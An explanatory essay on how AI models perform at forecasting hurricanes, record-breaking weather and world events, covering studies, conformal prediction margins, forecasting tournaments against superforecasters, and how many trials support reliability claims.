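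DeepMind has continued to lead in track forecasting in 2026. James Franklin, a former NHC branch chief, compiled results for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific up to September 6. DeepMind's track errors were as much as 30% smaller than those of the official forecasts at five days. Its intensity forecasts were again about as accurate as NHC's, and a program that combines several models and corrects their biases did best. The first Atlantic hurricane did not form until October, so most of this evidence probably comes from the Pacific. DeepMind has also upgraded its model since 2025, so the two seasons may have tested slightly different systems.

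That first Atlantic hurricane, Isaias, came ashore near Destin in Florida. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that conventional models initially pointed towards southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's pointed to the western Florida Panhandle from the outset. *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026) reports that other AI models handled the storm very differently. DeepMind's good record therefore doesn't carry over to a new AI model, which still needs a record of its own.

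Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) puts the model's benefit at an extra day of warning. NHC's 2025 figures support that in some comparisons, such as in the eastern Pacific, where the model's four-day track error was only slightly larger than the official three-day error. In the Atlantic, however, its three-day forecasts were as accurate as official forecasts made about 63 hours ahead, a gain of roughly nine hours.

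People who have to act on a forecast need it to be consistent as well as accurate on average. For Hurricane Lowell, which brushed the westernmost Hawaiian islands in September 2026, DeepMind's track errors were much smaller than those of the official forecast, but its forecasts kept shifting from one run to the next. Franklin thought the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner. NHC gives up a little accuracy for consistency because officials planning an evacuation can't change their plans every six hours.

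### The dispute over record-breaking weather

Most hurricanes resemble earlier ones, so to test AI models outside the range of past weather, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, looked only at record-breaking weather. They used ERA5, the European centre's reconstruction of past weather, which combines observations with a physics model on a global grid. For each of about 244,000 land cells and each calendar month, they found the hottest, coldest and windiest values between 1979 and 2017, the main training period of the AI models. Anything beyond those values in 2020 counted as a record. There were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, though a single heatwave contributes many records because it covers many cells.

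Zhang and colleagues compared three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, with HRES, the European centre's high-resolution physics model. The AI models mostly had smaller errors across all weather, but HRES had smaller errors on record-breaking events at almost every lead time. The AI models predicted too few records and underestimated how extreme the actual ones were, by an amount that grew almost in proportion to the margin over the old record. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the models behave as if they had a soft cap near the most extreme value in their training data. They recommended running physics and AI models in parallel.

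Critics replied that the study compared two different kinds of forecast. GraphCast and similar models are trained to minimise squared error, so they predict the average of all the futures that might follow from today's weather. That average is milder than the most extreme of those futures. HRES instead calculates a single possible future.

Suppose that on each of 100 days the temperature is equally likely to reach 34, 36, 38, 40 or 42°C, and each value occurs on 20 days. The local record is 39°C. A perfect forecaster who must give one number and wants the smallest squared error should predict 38°C every day. Over the 100 days, the errors cancel out. But the 40 days that broke the record averaged 41°C, so the forecasts for those days were 3°C too low on average. For the 20 days that reached 42°C, they were 4°C too low. The error grows with the margin by which the record is broken, even though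 the forecaster has no cap on its predictions and knows all that can be known about the weather.

Another forecaster predicts 41°C every day. On the record days, their root-mean-square error is 1 degree, against 3.2 for the perfect forecaster. But they also predict 60 records that never happen, and their error over all 100 days is 4.1 degrees, against 2.8 for the perfect forecaster.

Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, prove the general result. If μ is the ideal average forecast, Z the outcome and u any threshold that Z might or might not exceed, then

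E[μ − Z | Z > u] < 0,

and raising u can only leave this bias unchanged or make it worse. The remedy is to ask for probabilities and to score every day. In the example, the right forecast is a 40% chance of a record each day, which earns a Brier score of 0.24. Predicting a record with certainty every day scores 0.60.

Zhang and colleagues ran checks for this problem. In one, they compared HRES with GraphCast on cases where both had predicted a record, whether or not one occurred, and HRES still did better. They also expected AI models that forecast probabilities to have similar trouble, because those models learn from the same historical data. Physics World (2026) reported that they were testing this, which an argument about averages could not settle without new evidence.

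### Two replies and a third study

In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (October 2026) scored temperature forecasts from two AI ensembles, DeepMind's WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, and from the European centre's physics ensemble. The forecasts were for land temperatures in 2022, up to five days ahead. Depending on the lead time, 39% to 45% of the heat records were hotter than all 50 of the physics ensemble's forecasts. The corresponding share was 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11% to 21% for WeatherGen.

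These percentages also cover only record-breaking days, so the same objection applies. Even with a perfect 50-member ensemble, the outcome would exceed every member's forecast 1 time in 51 overall, and more often when a record was broken. WeatherNext 2 also has a slight advantage because it has 64 members. But it also did better on scores that count every day. Three days ahead, its Brier score for heat records was 24% better than the physics ensemble's, and it predicted about as many records as occurred.

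Wessel and colleagues also applied a standard statistical correction to the physics ensemble, fitted on its forecasts from 2018 and 2019. After the correction, only 9% to 16% of records lay above every member's forecast. Much of the physics ensemble's problem was therefore that its members' forecasts were too close together, which is easy to fix. But the corrected ensemble predicted too many records, and its Brier score improved by only 14%.

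Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four AI ensembles on heat, cold and wind, also in 2022, on a coarser grid and up to ten days ahead. They measured records against 1979–2021 rather than 1979–2017. WeatherNext 2 trained on data through 2021, so the shorter baseline would have counted some values as records even though they were within the range of its training data. Their main score was a CRPS that counts only the part of the forecast beyond the record. Two days ahead, the AI ensembles beat the physics ensemble by 18% to 34% for heat and 34% to 41% for cold. At ten days, the advantage shrank to 2% to 10% for heat and 9% to 17% for cold.

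The results for wind were weaker. In two-day forecasts, three of the AI ensembles were 16% to 19% better than the physics ensemble, but the fourth, a small version of DeepMind's GenCast, was 29% worse. In ten-day forecasts of winds far beyond the old record, WeatherNext 2's Brier score was 21% worse than the physics ensemble's. Only one of the four AI systems beat the physics ensemble at every lead time and every margin above the old record.

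Even the heat results are less reassuring than the headline scores suggest. Van Velthoven and colleagues split the score into days that broke a record and days that did not. Two days ahead, about 99% of WeatherNext 2's advantage for heat came from days without a record, when it assigned lower probabilities to records that never happened. Avoiding false alarms is a real skill, but a city that wants to know whether a model will predict the next deadly heatwave needs evidence from days when records fell. For the most extreme heat, that evidence consists of 28 cases in which the temperature passed the old local record for the month by more than twice the year-to-year standard deviation of that month's maximum.

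The choice of reference data can reverse the ranking. Nobody measures the average temperature of a whole grid cell, so researchers compare forecasts with one of two estimates: ERA5, or the analysis from which HRES starts its forecasts. Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 heat records for 2022 in ERA5 and 795,818 in the HRES analysis, and only 317,268 appeared in both. Van Velthoven and colleagues took one set of heat records from 2020 and the same two-day forecasts, and changed only the reference:

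| Typical error on the same heat records (°C) | Against ERA5 | Against the HRES analysis |
|---|---|---|
| GraphCast | 1.42 | 1.40 |
| HRES | 2.27 | 0.87 |

GraphCast, which was trained on ERA5, did better than HRES when both were scored against ERA5, but worse when both were scored against HRES's own analysis. Zhang and colleagues had followed common practice and scored each model against its own reference, so the models were not tested on the same data.

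Weather stations provide a more neutral comparison, although both references draw on their readings. At 5,778 stations, WeatherNext 2's Brier score for heat records was 10% better than the physics ensemble's at 72 hours and 19% better at 84 hours. But about half of the station records were hotter than any member of the AI ensembles predicted, compared with 62% to 63% for the physics ensemble. A thermometer can record a local peak that people experience but that the average over a grid cell smooths away.

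Zhang also co-wrote a third study that month, which goes a long way towards explaining the disagreement. Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, compared HRES with three AI models that each give a single number, all against the HRES analysis for 2022. If 100 heat records occur, their figures imply the following for HRES and for Aurora, one of the AI models:

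| | Records predicted | Records missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 53 | 47 | 99 |
| Aurora | 27 | 73 | 11 |

HRES catches 26 more records than Aurora but raises 88 more false alarms. Someone who must use the forecasts without adjusting them should prefer HRES if a missed record does more than about 3.3 times as much harm as a false alarm, and Aurora otherwise. Scores based only on observed records ignore false alarms and favour HRES. The study's main alternative score can penalise a false alarm three times as heavily as a comparable miss, and it favours Aurora.

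Biegert and colleagues separated calibration from informativeness and found that the models' forecasts were about equally informative about extremes, with Pangu-Weather's somewhat less so. An earlier study, *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026), recalibrated every model's forecasts in the same way and found GraphCast and Fuxi the most informative in most settings.

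The claim that AI models cannot forecast heat beyond the historical record now looks too strong. The question is still partly open for wind, because HRES had smaller errors than the AI models on observed wind records whichever reference Van Velthoven and colleagues used. A local record is also a limited test of extrapolation. London broke its own record when it passed 40°C in July 2022, but a global model's training data include temperatures of 40°C in many other places.

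Both replies are backtests on a single year, as were the original study's tests on 2018 and 2020. The training data of WeatherNext 2 ended before 2022, which rules out the simplest kind of leakage. But its developers designed it after 2022 was over, and all three research groups chose their scores when the outcomes were already known. The hurricane record is shorter but prospective, which makes it the better reason to trust an AI model next season.

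### Error margins that come with a guarantee

Forecasters who can't rule out distribution shift can still try to give realistic margins of error. The cone on the National Hurricane Center's maps, for example, consists of circles around the predicted positions, each large enough to contain two-thirds of the official forecast errors from the previous five years. For 2026, the three-day circle in the Atlantic has a radius of 95 nautical miles.

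Conformal prediction gives this idea a mathematical guarantee. It sorts a model's errors on n past cases outside its training data from smallest to largest. To cover the outcome with probability 1 − α, it sets the margin equal to the error with rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With 99 past errors and a target of 90%, that is the 90th smallest. If the new case is like the old ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, so it has a 90% chance of being no larger than the margin. The guarantee holds even if the model is poor, though the margin will be wide.

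The guarantee requires exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the old and new cases is equally probable. A change in conditions violates exchangeability. The average error of official three-day intensity forecasts in the Atlantic rose 45%, from 10.9 knots in 2020–2024 to 15.8 knots in 2025. If errors follow a bell curve that widened by the same proportion, a margin that covered 90% of outcomes in the earlier years would have covered about 74% in 2025.

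If only the inputs have changed, and someone knows how, reweighting the past errors can restore the guarantee. Each past case gets the weight

w(x) = p_new(x) / p_old(x),

the frequency of its conditions now divided by their frequency in the record. Suppose 10 of 100 past forecasts were for storms over very warm water, and 5 of those 10 were wrong by more than 20 knots. Of the other 90, only 2 were. A margin of 20 knots therefore covered 93% of cases. If 30% of next season's storms will be over very warm water, each of the 10 cases counts 3 times and each of the other 90 counts 0.78 times. The expected share of larger errors rises to (5 × 3 + 2 × 0.78) / 100, or about 17%, so the margin has to be wider to keep its coverage. (The full method also gives the new case a weight, which widens the margin a little further.)

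Reweighting cannot help with water warmer than any in the record, because there are no past errors from such water to count more heavily. The method can then guarantee only an infinite margin. Reweighting also fails under concept shift, when storms over the same water begin to behave differently.

Adaptive conformal inference, which the statisticians Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed in 2021, needs no assumption about how conditions change. It adjusts the margin after every outcome. The forecaster still wants to miss a share α of outcomes in the long run, but sets each margin using a working rate α_t, which changes by the rule

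α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t).

Here err_t is 1 if the outcome fell outside the margin and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the step size. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.05, a miss lowers the working rate by 0.045, which widens the next margin. A success raises it by 0.005, so nine successes offset one miss.

Adding up the changes over T forecasts gives

average of err_t = α + (α_1 − α_{T+1}) / (γT).

The working rate always stays in or near the range from 0 to 1. Below 0, the margin includes every possible value, so the forecaster can't miss and the rate rises again. Above 1, the margin includes nothing, so the forecaster must miss and the rate falls. The difference α_1 − α_{T+1} therefore stays bounded while γT keeps growing. If the working rate starts at 0.1, the share of misses after 1,000 forecasts is within 1.9 percentage points of 10%, even if the climate changes completely during that time.

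### A kept guarantee and a missed flood

Suppose a river authority uses this rule, with a small step size of γ = 0.005, to give a 90% range for the next day's water level. Over 10,000 days, about 27 years, the rule guarantees that between 8.2% and 11.8% of levels will fall outside the range. During that time, a great flood lasts ten days, and the river rises above the range on all ten. If the other 990 misses fall on ordinary days, when the river is only a few centimetres above or below the range, the miss rate is exactly 10%. The guarantee holds even though the range was wrong on every day of the flood, when the forecasts mattered most.

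The rule responds during the flood, but ten misses in a row lower the working rate only from 0.1 to 0.055. The range widens only as much as it would if the river had become somewhat less predictable, even though the water is metres above anything in the record.

A larger step size makes the rule respond faster. With γ = 0.05, three misses in a row take the working rate from 0.1 to below 0, so the range on the fourth day includes every possible level. That range can't be wrong, but it doesn't help the authority decide whether to evacuate the town. The step size makes no difference on the first day of the flood, because the rule reacts only to misses that have already happened.

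## AI forecasters of world events: what live tournaments show

Elections, wars and interest rates, unlike hurricanes, depend on what people decide, and the patterns behind those decisions can change without warning. For years the best forecasts of such events came either from prediction markets or from superforecasters, people selected for top accuracy in past forecasting tournaments. (In a prediction market, traders buy and sell contracts that pay, say, $1 if an event happens. A price of 36 cents implies a chance of about 36%.)

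Since 2024, live tournaments have tested how well AI can forecast world events. The best AI systems now score about the same as the best human forecasters on questions that resolve within a few months. How much this result shows about AI's forecasting skill depends on which humans the systems competed against and whether the systems had a market price to copy.

### How a language model becomes a forecaster

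The simplest AI forecaster is a general-purpose language model given a news summary and a prompt. Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs dozens of these bots to compare the underlying models. In its published prompt, Metaculus tells the model to write down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and one scenario for each answer. It also tells the model that "the world changes slowly most of the time" and to finish with a probability.

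Better systems do more research. Cassi AI's system, which led the field in July 2026, breaks each question into sub-questions, writes search queries for them, and discards pages that are irrelevant or out of date. Several models then make forecasts, and another model reads their reasoning and sets the final probability. The system in *AIA Forecaster* (2025) similarly uses a supervisor to reconcile the forecasts of several searching agents. These systems can research a question more thoroughly than most people would. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that an agent built by the startup Preseen read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and checked Vatican newsletters for the Pope's travel plans for another.

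Many builders finish by correcting the probabilities statistically. The usual method, Platt scaling, turns a probability p into a new one, p′, using

ln(p′ / (1 − p′)) = a + b ln(p / (1 − p)),

where a and b come from the system's past forecasts. If the system has hedged too much, b is above 1. With a = 0 and b = 1.5, a forecast of 70% becomes 78%, and 30% becomes 22%.

In the first year of Metaculus's bot tournaments, a simple bot running the newest model could finish in the top five. The software built around the model has mattered more since then. *AI forecasting in 2026* (Metaculus, 2026), a review of the site's own analyses and other research, estimates that by autumn 2025 this software improved the best systems about as much as nine months of progress in the models did.

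### Why backtests of AI forecasters leak

Live questions take months to resolve and can't be rerun once the news has moved on, so builders of AI forecasters would like to practise on old ones. But *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* warns that repeatable tests risk leaking the answers to the forecaster.

A model may have learned the outcome of a past event in training, and telling it to ignore what it knows does not work. Metaculus cites an experiment that found a 52% gap in Brier score (where lower is better) when models had to pretend not to know the outcome. A search tool can also reveal the outcome. A builder can restrict the tool to pages from before the event, but Google sometimes gives a page the wrong date, and a news site may have updated an old article afterward.

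Several claims that AI had matched top humans came from tests of this kind. In 2024, Phan and colleagues reported a Brier score of 0.0934 on 177 old Metaculus questions, compared with 0.0952 for the human crowd. According to Metaculus, the system scored 0.0999 before Platt scaling, a correction the researchers had not applied to the crowd's forecasts. The result also failed to replicate on other questions.

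*AIA Forecaster* scored 0.108 on two sets of resolved questions, against 0.111 for superforecasters. Its developers found leaks in 1.65% of the search results. An agent reads many results for each question, so the share of questions affected is higher. If leaks fall at random and the agent reads 20 results per question, that share is about 28%. A live test on 64 markets was too small to show whether the system was more or less accurate than the market consensus.

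Backtests are still useful for development. FutureSearch's *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026) describes a bot that the company built mostly using resolved questions. The company still treats live tournaments as the authoritative test, which seems right.

### How ForecastBench works

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) runs ForecastBench, the only large live benchmark that compares AI with superforecasters. Every two weeks it releases 500 yes-or-no questions about future events. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, describes two kinds. Half are dataset questions, which a program generates from public data series. One was whether the Philippines would have more riots in the 30 days before December 27, 2025 than its average over the previous year. The other half are market questions, taken from prediction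 markets and forecasting sites. One was whether fighting between India and Pakistan would cause at least 100 military casualties by the end of September 2025.

ForecastBench has two leaderboards. The baseline leaderboard ranks models that work without tools or market prices. On the tournament leaderboard, entrants may use any tools, and FRI shows them the market's price for each market question. The price is from the day FRI builds the question set, usually ten days before the forecasts are due.

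Entrants join at different times and answer different questions, so FRI adjusts their scores for difficulty. For dataset questions, it treats each score as the sum of a forecaster effect and a question effect, estimates both from all the forecasts, and removes the question effect. For market questions, it subtracts the market's own squared error:

adjusted score = (forecast − outcome)² − (market price − outcome)²

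The adjusted score uses the market price on the day the forecasts are due. Suppose that price is 80% and a forecaster says 90%. If the event happens, the adjusted score is 0.01 − 0.04 = −0.03, which is better than the market. If it does not happen, the score is 0.81 − 0.64 = 0.17, which is worse. Anyone who submits the market price scores zero.

New entrants wait 50 days before they appear on the tournament leaderboard, because FRI found that it needs about that long to estimate their accuracy reliably. A preliminary leaderboard ranks them sooner, using only dataset questions, but it can mislead. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard in March 2026, but only one still did by mid-April.

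Since March 2026 the leaderboards have shown a Brier Index, which equals (1 − √Brier score) × 100. Always forecasting 50% scores 50, and perfect foresight scores 100. *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* (Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds) originally called the index strictly proper. A reader noticed that on a single question the index depends only on the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, which rewards forecasters for exaggerating their confidence. Forecasting Research Institute staff conceded the error. The rankings are unaffected because they follow the average Brier score.

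### The parity finding of July 2026

In the original *ForecastBench* study (2024), expert forecasters clearly beat the best language model on a sample of 200 questions. By October 2025 the gap had narrowed, with superforecasters at an adjusted Brier score of 0.081 and the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, at 0.101.

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The p-value for Cassi's system was 0.41, meaning that if it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least this large 41% of the time. The p-values were 0.16 and 0.15 for two xAI entries and 0.14 for Google DeepMind's entry. A p-value of 0.14 is compatible with equal accuracy, but a slightly less accurate forecaster would also often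 get a similar result.

Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which no AI had done before. FRI considers market questions a better test of human-like judgment, since looking up data and computing historical frequencies helps more on dataset questions. On the preliminary leaderboard, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on dataset questions.

FRI cautioned that the results could shift as more questions resolve, that many of the confidence intervals overlap substantially, and that the evidence fits parity better than an AI lead. It last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, and it acknowledges that the statistical link between those predictions and current results weakens with time. It promised a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, but no results seem to have appeared by early December. Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting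 Agenda* on November 19 that AI equals or beats top humans on ordinary questions, and the ForecastBench evidence he linked to was still the July post.

Many commentators on these results have a commercial interest in them. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions to governments and companies, and Metaculus offers its professional forecasters for hire. FutureSearch, Mantic and Preseen sell AI forecasts, and de Neufville works with Preseen. FRI is a research organisation, and a grant from the foundation Open Philanthropy pays for ForecastBench.

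### A human baseline from 2024

A week later, Good Judgment replied to FRI with *Not So Fast*, which objects to comparing AI systems that keep improving with a human score fixed in July 2024. The superforecasters behind that score worked mostly alone and had many questions to answer in little time. Good Judgment normally has at least 16 of them discuss a question and update their forecasts, and earlier randomised research found that teams beat individuals. So if AI has reached parity, it is with superforecasters who were rushed and worked mostly alone. Nobody has yet used ForecastBench to compare AI with a superforecaster team working at its best.

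The baseline's age also matters because no recent AI system has answered the same questions as the superforecasters. On dataset questions, FRI has to compare the two through a chain of models that overlap in time, and each link adds error. On market questions, FRI compares both with the market's own error, which works only if markets were about as accurate in 2024 as they are now. If markets have improved since then, beating them by a given margin is harder in 2026 than it was for the superforecasters.

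Metaculus cites an experiment with 991 people in which an assistant based on GPT-4 Turbo, now an old model, made human forecasts 24% to 28% more accurate. Superforecasters already use AI for research, so the next human baseline will measure people and AI together unless FRI forbids it. Such a baseline would fairly represent what a client can buy, but it would not show how well people forecast unaided.

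### Forecasts that track the market price

Bastani and colleagues reported in October 2025 that several models were copying the market prices in their prompts. GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated with the prices at 0.994 and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions. Copying works well because market prices are accurate, but it gives the user no information beyond the price itself. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports that collective forecasts generally matched how often events happened across about a million resolved questions from four platforms, though with systematic bias in some highly consequential areas.

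In *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026) tried to measure how much the entrants add. Dominus recalculated the scores on 423,396 resolved market forecasts, using ForecastBench's public data and code as of August 11. Of the 527 entries with at least 50 resolved market questions, 442 scored significantly worse than the market price. None scored significantly better once Dominus had corrected for the number of tests.

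The correction is necessary because, among 527 entries with no edge, about a dozen would beat the price convincingly by luck. Dominus used the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which aims to keep false discoveries to 5% of all discoveries. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th value is at most 0.05k/m, and accepts those k results. With 527 tests, a result accepted on its own needs a p-value below about 0.0001. The two lowest p-values were 0.004, for Cassi's system, and 0.017, for the superforecasters.

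Most of the 527 entries were never contenders, though, and including them makes the significance threshold stricter for those that were. Dominus counts 90 entries that were not clearly worse than the price. Even with only 90 tests, the threshold would be about 0.0006, and Cassi would still not meet it.

Dominus argues that Cassi and the superforecasters should be judged without the correction, because others had singled them out before the analysis. This is reasonable for the superforecasters, whom FRI chose before anyone had a score. It is less convincing for Cassi, which FRI singled out because it already led, and that lead must have come from largely the same forecasts. So there is fair evidence that the superforecasters beat the market on these questions, though it comes from only 57 resolved market questions. The evidence that Cassi beats the market on them is suggestive.

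The figure of 442 also makes the losers look slightly worse than they were. Dominus describes them as losing to the price they were shown in the prompt, but the adjusted score uses the price on the due date, ten days later. The later price was more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.077 against 0.084 for the price in the prompt. On the public leaderboard, 239 of 273 entries scored no better than copying the later price would have, and 204, still about three-quarters, scored no better than copying the price in the prompt.

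FRI's method notes confirm the premises of the recalculation: the frozen prices, the use of the market's error to measure difficulty, and the copying. The notes do not contain the counts, which are the work of one unnamed person. Dominus links the code, lists nine limitations and credits FRI with having disclosed every effect first. The general pattern therefore deserves more confidence than the exact numbers. That pattern shows only that forecasts were close to the price, which may be the result of copying or of good independent research.

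FRI gave its baseline models the same questions with and without the price, which shows more directly how much the price helps. By Dominus's calculation, the models had a typical Brier Index of 51.5 without it, barely better than always forecasting 50%, and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9. Cassi scored 76.6 and the superforecasters 75.6, both well above that.

The recalculation also explains why the superforecasters' score on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although they had made no new forecasts. In April, the best AI had scored 75.8. The index is scaled to the average difficulty of all the market questions, and later questions were harder, which lowered everyone's score. Cassi moved ahead because its new entry beat the market by a wider margin than the superforecasters had, not because of the rescaling, which keeps the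 order of the entrants.

A forecaster who is worse than the market can still be worth consulting. *AIA Forecaster* lost to the market consensus, but an average of the two beat the market alone. Suppose the market is typically 10 percentage points from the true probability and an AI system 12. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, the typical error of their average is

√(10² + 12² + 2 × 0.3 × 10 × 12) / 2 ≈ 8.9 points.

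If the correlation is 0.99 because the system mostly copies the market, the typical error is about 11 points, and the user would do better to ignore the system. Buyers of AI forecasts should therefore ask how much the forecasts improve on the market price, as well as how accurate they are.

The best human forecasters may be able to beat prediction markets. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) gives superforecasters a Brier score of 0.086 on 16 races, against 0.101 for the market, with the Alaska race still undecided. But Good Judgment scored its own product, and 16 races decided on the same night largely share the same national swing. The article also reports a Financial Times backtest on US interest-rate decisions in which an AI system only matched the market. According to its own explanations, the system relied heavily on market-based trackers.

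### Bots against professionals on the same questions

Metaculus avoids relying on an old human baseline by having people and bots answer the same new questions. In its FutureEval tournaments, developers enter bots for prize money, and a team of ten professional forecasters ("Pros") answers a subset of the questions. The bots cannot see the Pros' forecasts. In spring 2026, 173 bots answered 297 questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter, and the Pros answered 99 of them. Metaculus formed a team of the ten bots that did best on the questions the Pros did not answer, so a bot could not make the team through luck on the shared questions. It then combined each team's forecasts, using the median for yes-or-no questions.

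The comparison uses a logarithmic score. On a yes-or-no question, the bot team's head-to-head score is

100 × ln(bots' probability for what happened / Pros' probability for it).

If the Pros gave 50% to what happened and the bots 41%, the bots score about −20. If the bots gave 49.9%, they score about −0.2. The results so far come from Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* and, for the latest season, from Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*:

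| Season | Bot team's average score against the Pros | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 (calculated from the p-value) |

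The bots made no visible progress against the Pros for a year and then nearly closed the gap. The intervals for mid-2025 and spring 2026 are far apart, so the improvement is real, at least on the kinds of questions Metaculus asks. Good Judgment's July reply to FRI cited Metaculus's finding that Pros led every comparison by a large margin. That was no longer true by September, when Wilson (2026) published the spring results in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*.

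In summer the p-value was 0.935, meaning that two equally good teams would show a gap at least this large 93.5% of the time. This is not the probability that the teams are equally good, since a small or noisy test can produce a high p-value even when one side is much better. The summer figures imply a standard error of about 3.2 points, so the Pros could plausibly be 6 points better or 6 points worse than the bots. The spring interval was narrower, so summer's smaller gap is weaker evidence than spring's larger one that the two teams are close.

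To show that bots are as good as Pros for practical purposes, Metaculus would have to set an acceptable difference in advance, as the MASAI researchers did with their 20% margin for interval cancers. Metaculus set no such margin, and it warns that the spring result "should not be confused with a tie". With a margin of 5 points, the spring result would just have passed, since the bots were at most 4.87 points worse, and the summer result would have failed.

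The teams also reached similar averages in different ways. In spring the Pros did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were larger. The bots were slightly ahead on numerical questions and behind on the other types, though the samples are too small to conclude much.

Individual Pros still do better than individual bots. In spring, nine of the ten Pros beat every bot. In summer, four did, and Pros took six of the top ten places. A company that buys one bot's forecasts gets less accuracy than the ten-bot team offers. In spring, the best single bot scored −4.51 against the Pro team, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Adding more bots eventually lowers a team's score because the weak ones make its forecasts worse. In summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

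### The Metaculus Cup

The Metaculus Cup is an open contest in which people and bots answer about fifty questions a season. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that humans took the first two places in spring 2026 and Preseen's AI came third. On August 20, during the summer season, a bot called laertes was first and bots held five of the top ten places.

De Neufville compares these results to exhibition matches. The comparison is fair because a contest of fifty questions depends heavily on luck, and the more bots enter, the more likely one is to finish near the top. A bot's rank also depends on the other entrants. One of Metaculus's plain bots came 33rd of 1,130 in the spring Cup, in the top 3%, but it was also 33rd among the 54 entrants who answered more than three-quarters of the questions, which is below the middle.

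### How much better AI forecasters could become

Kapoor and Narayanan, who compiled the evidence on leakage across the sciences, expect AI to stay close to trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events. They think nobody could know enough beforehand to remove much of the remaining error.

The expected Brier score of a forecast is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), where p is the forecast and q is the chance of the event given everything that anyone could know when the forecast is due. Better forecasting can reduce only the first term. Suppose q is 20% and a good human forecaster says 30%. The human's expected score is 0.01 + 0.16 = 0.17. A perfect forecaster's would be 0.16, only about 6% better. If most questions are like this, AI has little room to outperform good human forecasters, however capable it becomes.

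But nobody can observe q for a single election or war, so nobody knows how much room for improvement is left. The limit also depends on how much a forecaster can know. A human team is unlikely to read every local newspaper and official document that bears on a question, while an AI system might. De Neufville wrote in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters, but he has since changed his mind, partly for this reason. He now thinks that people often rely on judgment because they have no time for analysis. Warren Hatch of Good Judgment disagrees. He thinks that machines are backward-looking and that people will still have a role where data are sparse and conditions are changing.

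In October 2025, Bastani and colleagues extrapolated from past progress and estimated that the best models' Brier score was improving by 0.016 a year and would match the superforecasters' in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. In March 2026, FRI moved its estimate to March or May 2027, depending on whether it extrapolated from Brier scores or the Brier Index. Four months later, it announced that AI had probably already reached parity. The extrapolations correctly predicted that AI would keep improving, but they were not much use for predicting when it would reach parity.

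Extending the linear trend can't show where progress will stop. Improving by 0.016 a year from GPT-4.5's score of 0.101 would lead to zero, or perfect foresight, by about 2031. Progress has to slow before then, and the disagreement is about whether it will slow near the human score or well below it. The evidence so far fits both views. Bots caught up with the Pros in spring 2026 and were still level in summer, which could be the start of a plateau or a stage before they overtake the Pros. If they stay level for several more seasons while the underlying models keep improving, Kapoor and Narayanan will look right. A clear and lasting lead for the bots on the same questions would count heavily against their view.

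An AI that matches the best human forecasters can also be inaccurate on subjects that both find hard. Alexander notes that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026 they gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous math problems, by the end of the year, and AI solved one before the year ended. A contest that only compares forecasters with each other would not reveal an error they all share.

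## How many tested predictions a given level of trust requires

Metaculus's professionals and bots both forecast the same 99 questions in spring 2026, which were too few to show which group forecast better. The number of tested predictions needed depends mostly on how low a failure rate the user needs. About 30 trials without a failure can support a claim that a model fails less than one time in ten, while a claim of less than one failure in a million takes about 3 million such trials.

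### The rule of three

These figures come from a short calculation. Suppose a model has gone through n independent trials without a failure. (The user has to define failure beforehand, for example as a predicted protein structure with the wrong overall fold.) If the model fails with probability p on each trial, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that would make such a run only 5% likely:

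(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Claim: fails less than | Clean trials needed | Time at 500 trials every two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | One round |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | One round |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 12 weeks |
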